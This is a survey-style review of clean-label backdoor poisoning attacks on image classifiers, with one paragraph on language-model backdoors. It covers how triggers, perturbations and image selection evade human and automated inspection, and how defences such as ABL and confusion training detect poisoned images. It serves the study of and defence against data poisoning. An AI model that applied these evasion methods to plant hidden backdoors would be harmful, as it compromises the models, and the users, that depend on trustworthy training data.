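Omissions are harder to detect than wrong classes. If an image of a person, a car and a traffic light has only the labels "person" and "car", every label is correct. A reviewer who checks the labels against the image may well approve them, especially since honest annotators also overlook objects. Chen and colleagues' attacker makes approval more likely by omitting the object least closely associated with the others. When adding a false object, the attacker chooses one that often appears with the objects in the image.

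To find omissions, a judge must check every category that isn't on the list. For a COCO image with three labels, that means 77 further decisions. If the judge wrongly reported an object that wasn't in the image in just 1% of these decisions, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 54% of such images even if their lists were complete. Finding omissions would therefore require a much more accurate judge than confirming a single label does.

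Activation clustering can't examine the omissions, because it looks for poisoned images among those with the target label, and the attacker has removed that label. When Chen and colleagues tried it on images to which they had added a false "truck" label, it split the "truck" images into clusters of 56% and 44%, which gave no clear sign of an attack.

Counting combinations of labels might work better. If the attacker removes the label "traffic light" from every image that also shows a person and a car, no image in the poisoned set will have all three labels, although each pair can still occur. COCO's categories form 82,160 combinations of three, many of them naturally rare, so the defender would have to look for combinations that are missing from the set but common in similar data.

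A defender with trusted test images can also measure accuracy separately for each category. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Pascal VOC, Chen and colleagues' attack lowered average precision by about two percentage points overall but by around 20 points for the affected category. GCB left that category's precision almost unchanged, though its success rate was lower (67.5% to 70.1%, compared with 85.2% to 87.5%).

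## Why clean-label attacks were invented and how they work

Clean-label attackers alter images of the target class and leave the labels alone, the reverse of what label-only attackers do. Two groups developed these backdoors at about the same time, both to get past content-label checks. Turner and colleagues' filtering experiment led them to ask whether a backdoor needs clearly mislabelled images. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, argued that a trainer can find relabelled images by looking through the data or by running a classifier over it first.

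### Clean labels without a trigger

The term "clean-label" comes from an attack that has no trigger. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack meant to make a network misclassify one particular test image that the attacker can't alter. In the paper's example, a retailer wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer can't edit those emails but can influence the data the filter learns from. Turner and colleagues point out that earlier papers had called similar attacks "plausible", "defensible" or "visually indistinguishable".

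Clean-label attacks were invented partly to avoid detection, but also because they don't require access to the labelling. An attacker can put altered pictures online and wait for a program to collect them, and a human reviewer will then give each picture the label that fits its appearance. The retailer could get messages into a spam dataset by emailing people at the organisation that collects it. NIST calls this kind of attack realistic for the same reason, and gives the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared database and antivirus software labels them.

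Shafahi and colleagues used feature collisions, which Deep k-NN was later designed to detect. In a feature collision, a correctly labelled image, such as a frog, has nearly the same feature vector as the image the attacker wants misclassified, such as an airplane. In one experiment, they retrained only the last layer of an existing network to distinguish dogs from fish. A single poisoned image caused the target to be misclassified in all 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The task was unusually easy for the attacker because the layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it could fit any label.

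When the researchers trained all the layers, one poisoned image no longer worked. Training changed the early layers so that the network again grouped the poisoned frog with other frogs, while the airplane stayed with the airplanes. This corrected the flaw that the attack relied on. To prevent this, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target image into each poisoned one. With 50 such images, they got a network to classify a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of trials.

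Turner and colleagues regarded such attacks as limited because the attacker has to choose the test images in advance. They are also fragile. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced several attacks under common conditions. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials in a set-up close to the original, but in only 7% when they flipped the target image horizontally. The attack would probably also fail on a photograph of the same airplane from another angle. A trigger that works on almost any picture is therefore much more useful to an attacker, provided it can be planted with correct labels.

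### Why the network ignores the trigger

The network has to use the trigger to fit the label of a mislabelled truck. A poisoned image of a bird is correctly labelled in a clean-label attack, so the network can fit that label with what it learns from thousands of other birds, and it gains little from using the trigger as well.

Suppose the truck and the real bird are both labelled "bird", and the network gives that label a probability of 0.01 for the truck and 0.95 for the bird. The gradient is then about 20 times as large for the truck (0.99 against 0.05). The bird's gradient also shrinks as the network gets better at recognising birds, so a poisoned bird may have almost no influence on training by the time the network could learn the trigger from it.

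Turner and colleagues measured the effect by restricting the BadNets attack to images of the target class. They tried each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the target and poisoned between 0.4% and 100% of its images. The attack was ineffective with fewer than 300 poisoned images, although 75 mislabeled images are enough. The attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class when 25% of the target class (1,250 images) was poisoned.

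Poisoning too many images can expose the attack. When the researchers poisoned every image of the target class, the network relied on the trigger so completely that it failed to recognise the class without it. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to ten percentage points, which is what a network would lose by getting one class in ten entirely wrong. A buyer would notice that drop in a routine test.

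Barni and colleagues describe what the attacker needs in terms of sufficient and necessary conditions. With f for the network, v for the trigger and t for the target label, the network should satisfy both of these:

f(x + v) = t for images x of other classes

f(x) = t for ordinary images x of the target class

A network with the Trojan should assign the target label to any image with the trigger, but it should still recognize images of the target class without the trigger. If too few training images in that class have the trigger, the network doesn't learn to respond to it, but if too many do, the network may stop learning what the class looks like and misclassify images of the class that lack the trigger.

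The same obstacle exists in text. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) explains that a model is less likely to associate a trigger with a label that the text already fits. An attacker might still choose a clean-label attack because wrong labels can raise suspicion. In the paper's example of a dirty-label attack on a hate speech detector, a defender could notice a tweet full of hate speech labeled "no hate speech".

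### A faint signal on many images

Barni and colleagues' attack, which later papers call SIG, overcomes the obstacle by poisoning a large share of the target class. The attacker adds the same weak signal to each chosen image and changes nothing else. For MNIST, whose digits have a nearly uniform dark background, the signal was a gradual brightening from one side of the image to the other, which people hardly notice but a network can easily detect.

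The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, for four target digits. For the last column, the researchers made the signal twice as strong at test time as in training. An attacker can do this without making the training images any more conspicuous.

| Target digit | 20% of target class poisoned | 30% | 40% | 40%, with stronger signal at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77 | 71 | 85 | 96 |
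| 4 | 23 | 67 | 69 | 88 |
| 7 | 28 | 49 | 70 | 86 |
| 9 | 67 | 73 | 91 | 99 |

The choice of target class mattered a great deal when only 20% of the class was poisoned, and less at 40%. Below 20%, the success rate dropped quickly for every target. Even with 40% of the target class poisoned, the networks still classified more than 97% of ordinary digits correctly, so although the trigger was enough to produce the target label, they didn't need it to recognize the target digit.

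Barni and colleagues conclude that an attacker who keeps the labels correct has to poison about ten times as large a share of the images. They base this on a comparison with an earlier attack that changed labels and needed to poison 1% to 4%. If that range refers to the whole training set, the comparison is misleading, because 20% of one digit's images is only 2% of MNIST. Turner and colleagues' tests give a fairer comparison because they used the same trigger and dataset for both kinds of attack. In those tests, 75 poisoned images were enough when the labels were wrong, but 1,250 were usually too few when the labels were correct, a difference of more than tenfold.

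The attack was harder on photographs of traffic signs. The gradual brightening was difficult to detect against their varied backgrounds, so the researchers used a wave pattern of light and dark stripes. They poisoned 20% of one class, or about 200 images, and tried four targets. The success rate was between 26% and 73% with the weakest signal they used at test time, and between 78% and 93% with the strongest. These are averages over the seven kinds of sign on which the attack worked best, so the averages over all signs must be lower. Poisoning a larger share of the class made little difference.

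SIG had some success where Turner and colleagues' restricted attack mostly failed, even though both attacks only add a trigger to otherwise unaltered images and poison a similar share of the class. One likely reason is that SIG's signal covers the whole picture, while the BadNets pattern occupies a few pixels in one corner. Handwritten digits are also much simpler than the photographs in CIFAR-10, so a network may learn an added pattern more easily.

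An outsider might find it hard to supply a fifth of a class. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the name of each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. SIG therefore suits an insider or a company that provides a dataset better than someone who puts a few pictures online.

### Making the images hard to learn

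Turner and colleagues instead reduced the number of images needed. If a network ignores the trigger because it can recognise the picture, the attacker can make the picture harder to recognise. The label must still look right to a person, so the change has to be small.

They tried two ways of doing this before adding the trigger. One uses a generative network, which can produce pictures that lie between two others, to move an image slightly towards another class. A bird might become a little more like a frog. The other uses adversarial perturbations, the small calculated changes that turn a picture into an adversarial example. For an image x of a bird, the attacker looks for the altered image x′ that a separate, already trained classifier finds hardest to recognise as a bird:

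x′ = the image within distance ε of x that has the highest label loss for "bird"

The distance ε limits how much the picture can change. Attackers normally use such changes to fool a trained model, but here they use them to mislead a network during training. Changes that mislead one network often mislead others, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's network. When the researchers calculated the changes using a different type of network and a different set of photographs, the attack was weaker but still worked much better than the trigger alone.

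With adversarial perturbations, 75 poisoned images gave an attack success rate above 50% for half of the ten classes. The network's accuracy on ordinary images did not appear to decline. The generative method also beat the trigger alone, but by a smaller margin.

### Why hard images are not enough

The difference between the two methods puzzled the researchers at first, because both make images harder to classify. The researchers suggest that the trigger must do more than determine how the model classifies unclear images. At test time, the attacker will put the trigger on a sharp picture of a truck, where it must outweigh everything that looks like a truck.

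A simplified example with invented numbers shows what this requires. Suppose a network adds up the evidence for each class, and a clear picture gives its own class a 5-point lead. Every image in the table has the trigger and the label "bird".

| Training image | Lead from the picture itself | What the trigger must add for "bird" to win |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bird | "Bird" by 5 | Nothing |
| Picture hidden by heavy noise | None | Anything above 0 |
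| Bird altered so that networks recognise a truck | "Truck" by 5 | More than 5 |
| Real truck (dirty-label attack) | "Truck" by 5 | More than 5 |

A network that adds 1 point for the trigger can classify the noisy image as a bird, but it will still classify a clear truck with the trigger as a truck. The network learns to add more than 5 points only from the last two kinds of image. The altered bird therefore has much the same effect on the network as a mislabelled truck, although a person sees a bird with the right label.

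Turner and colleagues tested this explanation by adding random noise to the poisoned images. The attack became more effective with a little noise, which made the images harder to classify but left some of their features, and much less effective with a lot of noise, even though the images were then even harder to classify. The generative method probably has a milder version of the same problem, because its images are blurry and lack strong features of any class. Adversarial perturbations instead add features of a wrong class, which the trigger has to outweigh during training.

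The researchers also checked directly whether the network was using the trigger. They poisoned 300 images of automobiles with adversarial perturbations and measured the label loss on these images with and without the trigger throughout training. With the trigger, the loss was similar to the average for clean images and often much lower. Without it, the loss stayed high throughout, even though the network classified ordinary test images well. The network had hardly learned to recognise the altered automobiles and was relying on the trigger to classify them correctly. The researchers found the same pattern for the other classes.

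More recent work on language models suggests that backdoors planted with correct labels also differ inside the model from those planted with wrong labels. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into separate features, and examined the 60 features most closely connected with each backdoor. In every clean-label attack, at least 23 of the 60 were of a mixed type. The paper interprets this as a sign that the backdoor is often embedded in features the model also needs for its normal work. Dirty-label backdoors depended more on features of another type and were less entangled with normal processing. This fits how the two attacks work, since the content and the trigger in a clean-label example support the same answer. The overlap with normal processing may also make a clean-label backdoor harder to remove without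 damaging the model.

### Attack strength and plausible labels

Changing an image more makes the attack work better but makes the label less convincing. Turner and colleagues tried three strengths of adversarial perturbation. The table shows the results with 75 poisoned images, 1.5% of the target class.

| Strength | Appearance of the images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Labels plausible, little visible change | Above 50% for half of the ten classes |
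| Medium | A few images seem to belong to another class | Above 70% (airplane as the target) |
| High | Obvious distortion, many images seem to belong to another class | Above 70% (airplane as the target) |

The change of class is partly a result of how the perturbations were calculated, using classifiers trained to resist small adversarial changes. To mislead such a classifier, an attacker has to add features that people can recognise too, so a large change can make an airplane look like a bird. The attack is then no longer clean-label, because a person can also see that the picture and the label disagree.

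The researchers therefore used the low strength for their main tests. With the generative method, only one of the settings they tried was both effective and acceptable. The weaker settings worked no better than the trigger alone, and the strongest made the labels less plausible.

Hiding the trigger also weakens the attack. The black-and-white corner pattern of BadNets looks unnatural on a photograph even if the label is right, so the researchers also tried a much fainter version. With this version, 75 poisoned images no longer produced a working backdoor, but 300 did. As with SIG, the attacker could recover much of the lost effectiveness by using a more visible trigger at test time. When the faint pattern succeeded more than 20% of the time, switching to the full pattern at test time made the attack succeed almost always.

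Shafahi and colleagues had faced the same trade-off in an attack that used no trigger. The copy of the target that they blended into CIFAR-10 images was often hard to recognise at 30% opacity but noticeable at 50%. Reducing the opacity from 30% to 20% made the attack less successful.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested how well Turner and colleagues' attack works when the conditions change. They poisoned 500 images, or 10% of the target class, and counted how often the network misclassified a randomly chosen image with the trigger in 100 trials.

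| Conditions | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Close to one of the original set-ups, medium perturbation | 86% |
| A more common type of network | 80% |
| A larger trigger | 97% |
| Perturbation limited to half the size | 10% |
| Normalised data and random cropping and flipping in training | 1% |

The fall to 10% is the most serious problem for the attack. Turner and colleagues had found the labels plausible at the smaller limit but had occasionally seen an image that appeared mislabelled at the larger one. Much of the attack's strength in this test therefore came from changes that a careful reviewer might notice. The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, because for their main results Turner and colleagues limited the total change over the whole picture instead of the change to any single pixel.

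The fall to 1% is less surprising. Schwarzschild and colleagues used the original corner pattern as the trigger in this test, and random cropping and flipping, which are standard ways of adding variety to a training set, can move the pattern or cut it off. Turner and colleagues had already found that cropping and flipping made their original trigger essentially useless. When they repeated the pattern in all the corners, so that part of it always survived, the success rate with frogs as the target rose above 80% with 300 or more poisoned images. Cropping and flipping then helped the attack, perhaps because they made the pictures harder to learn.

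They also found that the poisoning rate alone is a poor measure of the danger. They kept the rate at 1% of the training set and varied the set's size. The attack succeeded in 4% of trials with 200 poisoned images among 20,000, and in 92% with 500 among 50,000. Defenders therefore can't assume that a poisoning rate that rarely worked on a small dataset is harmless on a larger one.

### What a person sees and what a classifier detects

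Clean-label attacks were originally meant to get poisoned images past human inspection. This is a narrower goal than evading detection, which is how their purpose is often described. In their 2018 manuscript, Turner and colleagues accept that a filter may flag the images as outliers, since no attacker can anticipate every filter. They argue that a person who then reviews a strange image will probably let it pass if the label is believable, because ordinary datasets contain many poor pictures.

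The researchers ran their own filter on the new attack, this time with 300 poisoned images in the training set. One of the images with adversarial perturbations was among the 20 training images with the lowest label probabilities, but its label looked correct. A random selection of 20 images would contain 0.12 poisoned ones on average, so the filter may have been slightly better than chance, although a single image is weak evidence. They then looked at the 20 poisoned images with the lowest label probabilities. Some of those made with the generative method were badly distorted, but none was clearly mislabelled.

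The attacker changes these images to raise one classifier's loss on the label, and the changes tend to raise the loss of other classifiers too. A trusted classifier may therefore detect a conflict between image and label that a person can't see. SIG instead adds a signal designed to leave a digit or traffic sign as easy to recognise as before, so a trusted classifier should agree with the label, as a person would. Both attacks are clean-label by the human standard, but a content-label check may detect the first and should find nothing wrong with SIG images.

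A reviewer may still notice that someone has altered the picture. In *WaNet*'s test of human inspection, trained testers mistook only 2.7% of traffic signs with SIG's wave pattern for genuine pictures. Barni and colleagues had themselves described the wave on traffic signs as not perfectly invisible. But the testers were looking for signs of tampering. A reviewer who only compares pictures with labels would approve a stop sign with faint stripes, because its label is still correct. Zeng and colleagues' professional reviewers had to consider both tampering and wrong labels, and they still missed most of the altered images with correct labels.

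Detection also depends on whether the reviewer sees the images together or one at a time. Shafahi and colleagues thought an auditor would be unlikely to flag their poisoned images unless the images appeared side by side. The same probably applies to a visible trigger, which looks much more suspicious on ten birds seen together than on one.

Plausible labels protect the attacker only if a person makes the final decision. If the defender automatically deletes every image that a trusted classifier flags, it doesn't matter whether a person would have believed the label. The defender would lose some difficult but genuine images, and an attack like SIG would probably survive.

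## How later clean-label attacks changed what inspectors can see

An inspector who finds every label plausible can still look for the trigger. The first label-consistent attack left a visible pattern on each poisoned image, and the SIG attack had to alter about a fifth of the images in a class, so an inspector who compared enough images might have noticed the trigger. Later attackers kept the trigger out of the training images, altered fewer of them, or chose triggers that look less artificial.

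### Poisoned images without the trigger

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) adapted feature collision to plant a backdoor. Its poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class, but their feature vectors resemble those of source-class images with the trigger on them. A network trained to classify such an image as a bird may therefore also classify a truck with the trigger as a bird, even though the trigger appears in none of its training images.

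"Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks" reports tests on pairs of ImageNet classes, with 100 poisoned images added to 800 clean ones in the target class. The classifiers correctly labelled 98.2% of ordinary images but only 43.7% of source-class images with the trigger. The BadNets attack, using the same number of wrongly labelled images, lowered accuracy on triggered images to 42.4%, so in this test keeping the labels correct and hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly less effective.

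However, the conditions favoured the attacker. The victim retrained only the last layer of a network whose features the attacker already knew, and the attack was weaker when the victim retrained three layers. It was also weaker with more classes. With 400 poisoned images, Saha and colleagues got the target label for 69.3% of triggered source images when there were 20 classes, but only 36% when there were 1,000.

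An inspector looking at a hidden-trigger image would see a normal photograph, perhaps with slight noise, and a label that fits it. Identifying one poisoned image wouldn't help much in finding the others, because it doesn't show the pattern to search for in the rest of the dataset, as a BadNets image does.

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) made a hidden trigger work on networks trained from scratch, where the earlier attack had failed. It used gradient matching, one of the methods that had largely evaded Deep k-NN. The attack succeeded 85.3% of the time with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images (1% of the training set and 10% of the target class), and 24.7% of the time with 50. These rates count triggered images from only one source class, which is easier than converting images from every class.

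### Fewer poisoned images

Turner and colleagues made pictures harder to recognise so that the network would rely on the trigger. Ngoc-Hieu Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Wicked Oddities*, instead looked for pictures that were already hard to recognise. Their attacker supplies the images for one class, sees only those images, and needs no access to the victim's network. The attacker puts the trigger on the images that least resemble the rest of the class.

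The table compares this with a random choice when 5% of the target class is poisoned, which is 0.5% of CIFAR-10 and 0.19% of the traffic-sign dataset. It gives the attack success rate, as a percentage, for the best of four ways of selecting images.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, selected | Traffic signs, random | Traffic signs, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 30.8 | 90.0 | 5.7 | 10.4 |
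| Blend | 28.9 | 47.7 | 36.4 | 47.0 |
| SIG | 50.3 | 81.7 | 47.6 | 54.9 |

Selection helped in every test, but far less on traffic signs. The baseline for BadNets on CIFAR-10 is surprisingly high, since other researchers found that its trigger hardly works on correctly labeled images, even when it is added to many more of them. Some of the success must therefore come from the specific trigger or training procedure.

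When attackers select which images to alter, an inspector has fewer altered images to find, but all of them are unusual examples of their class. An inspector who sorts the dataset by label loss would probably see them early. Their labels would still be correct, so the inspector would have to notice the trigger itself, which is easy with a BadNets pattern and difficult with a faint one.

Narcissus, an attack that Zeng, Pan and colleagues published in 2023, improves the trigger instead of the choice of images. The attacker uses images of the target class and some unrelated data to compute a faint pattern that a network readily learns as a feature of that class. The pattern covers the whole image, so inspectors have no suspicious patch to notice. When Nguyen and colleagues tested the attack with 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, it succeeded 56.2% of the time with randomly chosen images, 89.7% with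 hard ones and 13.1% with easy ones.

In *COMBAT*, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) alternate between training a network that generates the trigger and training a substitute for the victim's model. This fits the trigger to a model that is learning from poisoned data. They compare their attack with earlier ones on CIFAR-10, counting triggered images from all classes. The table shows the attack success rates in per cent.

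| Attack, all with correct labels | 2,500 poisoned images (half the target class) | 25 poisoned images (0.5% of the target class) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets trigger | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Label-consistent | 65.7 | 0.8 |
| SIG | 69.4 | 0.3 |
| Sleeper Agent | 60.9 | 9.1 |
| Narcissus | 89.1 | 47.9 |
| COMBAT | 97.7 | 72.3 |

Only Narcissus and COMBAT worked reasonably well with 25 images, or 0.05% of the whole set. But in that test, both attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, compared with 10 in the test with 2,500 images. An attacker can thus make up for using fewer images by altering each one more visibly.

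### Triggers that look less artificial

COMBAT's trigger differs from image to image, so a reviewer can't look for one repeated pattern. Huynh and colleagues also removed the trigger's finest details, which a computer can detect even when people can't. A detector that looks for such details caught all the CIFAR-10 images with the trigger before this change, but only 16.2% afterward.

A trigger can be strong enough to fool a network that has no backdoor. Without a safeguard, COMBAT's generator produced patterns that fooled a network trained on clean data 91.3% of the time. These patterns were adversarial examples, and the poisoning contributed little to their success. The researchers therefore penalised any pattern that misled a clean network, which reduced the figure to 6.6%. A high attack success rate is evidence of a backdoor only if the same trigger fails on an unpoisoned model.

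Other attackers make visible changes that look natural. BAAT edits a meaningful attribute of the picture, for instance by giving a person purple hair. The poisoned image may differ greatly from the original, but an inspector who has never seen the original can't compare the two. The attack in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* targets training sets that mix photographs with generated pictures. It adds the trigger to the image generator's internal representation, before the generator produces the finished picture.

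### Real objects as triggers

All the triggers above require the attacker to edit the test image digitally, which is impractical for someone standing in front of a camera. Using a real object as the trigger avoids this problem, but earlier attacks that did so relied on mislabeled training images. In a face recognition dataset, an inspector might find several pictures of one employee in sunglasses, all labeled as the chief executive.

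*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) describes an attack in which the inspector sees correctly named photographs without the sunglasses. The attacker slightly alters ordinary photographs of the target person so that training on them has much the same effect as training on the mislabelled photographs with sunglasses. The researchers could make out the shape of the sunglasses in enlarged images of the alterations alone, but a defender can't produce such images without the original photographs.

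The researchers poisoned 10% of the target class, or 26 to 30 images, which was less than 0.3% of the training set. When the victim retrained all the layers of an existing network, the gradient-matching version of the attack succeeded 99.1% of the time with sunglasses and 100% with a fake beard. Animals were harder because the object could appear anywhere in the picture and at any size. A tennis ball made the network classify a cat as a koala 75.3% of the time, and a phone made it classify a cat as a red panda 61.5% of the time. Poisoning with mislabelled photographs of cats with the objects gave rates of 73.0% and 56.4%. The researchers think this is because so few photographs can't show the object in enough positions, while the calculated changes combine features from many photographs.

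Each of these results is for a single pair of classes, and the choice of pair can affect the success rate. In an earlier version of the work, *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) tried the tennis ball with five other animals as the target. With the same share of the target class poisoned and the same limit on the changes, the success rates were between 10% and 36%. Later improvements to the method probably explain part of the difference.

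The earlier version also reports accidental activations, in which the wrong person or a different object sets off the backdoor. These activations could expose an attack after deployment even if every training image had passed inspection.

The attacker in these experiments also knew the victim's network type. In a further test with the tennis ball, poison made for one type succeeded 81.5% of the time on that type and at most 0.4% of the time on three others. Poison made for all four together succeeded between 87% and 94% of the time on three of them and 37% on the fourth. Combined poison helps an attacker who can list the likely types, but Dao and colleagues didn't test it on a type outside the list.

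### Images that arrive without labels

Much of the data on the web has no labels. Semi-supervised learning combines a small labelled set with many unlabelled images. Feng and Li (2023), in *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web*, studied attackers who can add images only to the unlabelled set. In their tests on CIFAR-10, 4,000 of the 50,000 training images had labels.

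Adding a trigger to unlabelled images from other classes worked only about 9% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing. The network learns to recognise a truck with the trigger as a truck, so the trigger is never paired with a wrong label, which is what makes it useful in a dirty-label attack. Feng and Li then poisoned 500 unlabelled images of the target class, or 1% of the training set, using gradient matching to design a faint trigger. The network classified these images correctly and learned to associate the trigger with their class. The attack succeeded 87.1% to 97.1% of the time across six training methods. On photographed house numbers, the range was 28.7% to 79.6%.

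When images come without labels, an attacker can't mislabel them but can still poison them in ways that a content-label check would miss. To run the check, a defender must first label the images, and a careful annotator will label the poisoned ones correctly. When the researchers correctly labeled some of the poisoned images, the attack's success rate was 96.9%, almost the same as the 97.1% without labels.

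In self-supervised learning, an attack such as CTRL puts the trigger on images of the target class, so that the trigger and the class end up close together in feature space. Someone else may later train a small classifier on these features, using only clean labelled images. Checking those labels would not reveal the backdoor, because the poisoned images are in the self-supervised training set and the backdoor is already in the features.

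### What correct labels cost the attacker

Clean-label attacks are still generally weaker than dirty-label ones, as *HalluProbe* (2026) notes in a discussion of defences for vision-language models. Some of the best evidence comes from *SCR* (2026), in which Yang, Huang and colleagues tested a detector only on attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time. All eight dirty-label attacks they chose met this requirement on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. All four clean-label attacks met it on CIFAR-10, but only BAAT did on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. COMBAT, SIG and the label-consistent attack fell short on those two datasets in every configuration the researchers tried.

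Part of the reason is that a clean-label attacker can use only images of the target class. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 images, or 1% of the dataset, while COMBAT's best result on CIFAR-10 used 2,500. A dirty-label attacker can take images from any class, and Yang and colleagues poisoned 2,500 CIFAR-100 images for BadNets. When a dataset of the same size is divided into more classes, a clean-label attacker has fewer images to poison.

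Datasets with many classes may still be vulnerable despite this result. The 80% threshold was a rule for choosing test cases, and an attacker who can try repeatedly may accept a backdoor that works half the time. Other configurations might also have succeeded. *LoRA as Oracle*, a 2026 study of backdoor removal, reports working Narcissus triggers for both CIFAR-100 and traffic signs. In its tests, clean-label attacks were the hardest to trace to their target class.

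The group that ran the benchmark also produced much stronger counter-evidence. Six months earlier, its *Checkerboard* paper had introduced a clean-label attack that uses a faint, fine-grained pattern rarely found in natural photographs. The table shows the attack success rates the group measured, in per cent. All the attacks except BAAT, which makes larger changes, had to stay within the same limit on changes to each training image.

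| Attack | CIFAR-10, 20 images (0.4% of target class) | CIFAR-100, 50 images (10%) | 100 ImageNet classes, 520 images (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| SIG | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Narcissus | 0.5 | 11.4 | 10.3 |
| COMBAT | 6.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 |
| BAAT | 35.0 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| Checkerboard | 95.7 | 96.4 | 83.8 |

On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image gave the attack a 74.4% success rate, while the trigger worked at most 5.2% of the time on a clean network. The older attacks' failure on CIFAR-100 therefore does not reflect a general limit on attacks with correct labels.

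The table probably makes the older attacks look weaker than they are, because the researchers strictly limited how visible the changes to images could be. On CIFAR-10, COMBAT succeeded 72.3% of the time in its designers' test, which used 25 images and larger changes, and 6.1% of the time in this one, which used 20 images. Strong blurring reduced the new pattern's success rate to near zero on CIFAR-10 and to 10–13% on the ImageNet classes. Using a coarser pattern on more images brought the rate back above 50% in both cases.

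The practical danger of such an attack also depends on how many of a class's images one person can supply. Judging by Schwarzschild and colleagues' image searches, one website could sometimes supply the 10% that *Checkerboard* used on CIFAR-100, but not the 40% it used on the ImageNet classes.

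## What gives a poisoned image away when its label is correct

An attack like SIG poisons images but keeps their labels correct. If the attack succeeds, the poisoned images must have affected training differently from ordinary images of the same class, and detectors for clean-label attacks look for that difference.

A network can learn to predict the label "bird" more easily from the trigger than from wings or beaks, which vary in shape and position. A network that has learned this shortcut fits the poisoned images unusually well. It also gives them unusual feature vectors, because they share a trigger that the rest of their class lacks. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains that these vectors become more aligned with one another than with those of clean images in the class.

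These signs appear only in a network that has trained on the suspect data and at least begun to learn the trigger, so the independent judge in a content-label check would not show them. The defender can discard that network afterwards and train another on the cleaned data.

### Images that the network learns too quickly

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* tracked the average label loss on clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images under nine attacks. In the first few passes through the data, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean images under every attack. For six attacks, including the label-consistent one, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes, but it took longer to fall under SIG.

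Simply deleting the images with the lowest loss doesn't work well. The averages hide some poisoned images with a high loss, and a few attacks need only 50 or 100 images to succeed. If the defender waits longer before filtering, many clean images also have a low loss. The paper's method, ABL, therefore widens the gap during the first 20 of 100 passes by training with a modified loss:

modified loss = sign(label loss − γ) × label loss, with γ = 0.5

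Training lowers an image's label loss as usual until it falls below 0.5, when the training objective changes sign and pushes the loss back up. Clean images tend to stay near 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 for the stated label. The loss on poisoned images falls so steeply that many end up well below 0.5.

ABL then selects the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 passes, it raises the loss on those images while training normally on the rest. The selected images may be only a small fraction of the poisoned images, but they all share the same trigger and target label, so unlearning them weakens the whole backdoor.

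On CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the attack success rate of SIG from 99.5% to 0.1% and that of the label-consistent attack from 99.8% to 0%. Both attacks were strong, and ABL detects strong attacks most easily because the loss on their poisoned images falls fastest. For the loss measurements, the researchers poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, as many images as a whole class contains.

Later results vary widely. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports three runs of ABL against SIG on CIFAR-10, in which the attack still succeeded 29.0% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 31.9 percentage points. In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report attack success rates of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 and 90.6% on CIFAR-100. They give a poisoning rate of 5%, but a CIFAR-100 class has only 1% of the images, so they may have relabelled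 images from other classes, as the VDC tests did. The second score in Xu and colleagues' CLIP-guided defence relies on the same sign.

### Fit that survives disrupted training

Qi and colleagues object that most detectors let the attack run its course and then rely on the poisoned images to stand out. Their own method, confusion training, changes the training so that they do. It starts with a network trained on the suspect data and a small trusted set, 2,000 images in the main CIFAR-10 tests. Each further training step combines a batch of suspect images, with their stated labels, and a batch of trusted images with random wrong labels:

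loss = [loss on suspect batch + (λ − 1) × loss on mislabelled trusted batch] ÷ λ

The constant λ is large enough for the wrong labels to dominate. New wrong labels are drawn at every step, so the network can't memorise them.

The wrong labels break the usual connection between an image's content and its label, so the network can no longer recognise most clean birds. But the trusted images don't contain the trigger, so the link between the trigger and "bird" survives. Confusion training therefore flags an image if the network's prediction matches its label, whereas a content-label check treats a match between the judge and the label as a reason to keep the image.

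The full confusion training method runs in several rounds, each dropping the images with the highest loss so that poison makes up a larger share of the rest. Qi and colleagues used it to find all the label-consistent and SIG images in CIFAR-10, with false positive rates of 0.7% and 0.3% respectively. Activation clustering found none of the label-consistent images. With only 250 trusted images, confusion training still found all the poison in both attacks, but it also flagged 13.7% of the clean images in the label-consistent test. It also found at least 99.8% of the poisoned examples in a malware dataset.

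Confusion training gave stable results with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. It also assumes that a network can still learn the trigger after ordinary content has stopped predicting the labels. This assumption may fail when the trigger resembles ordinary content, as BAAT's edited attributes do. In a later benchmark by Yang and colleagues, confusion training found every BAAT image in CIFAR-10 but none in Tiny ImageNet.

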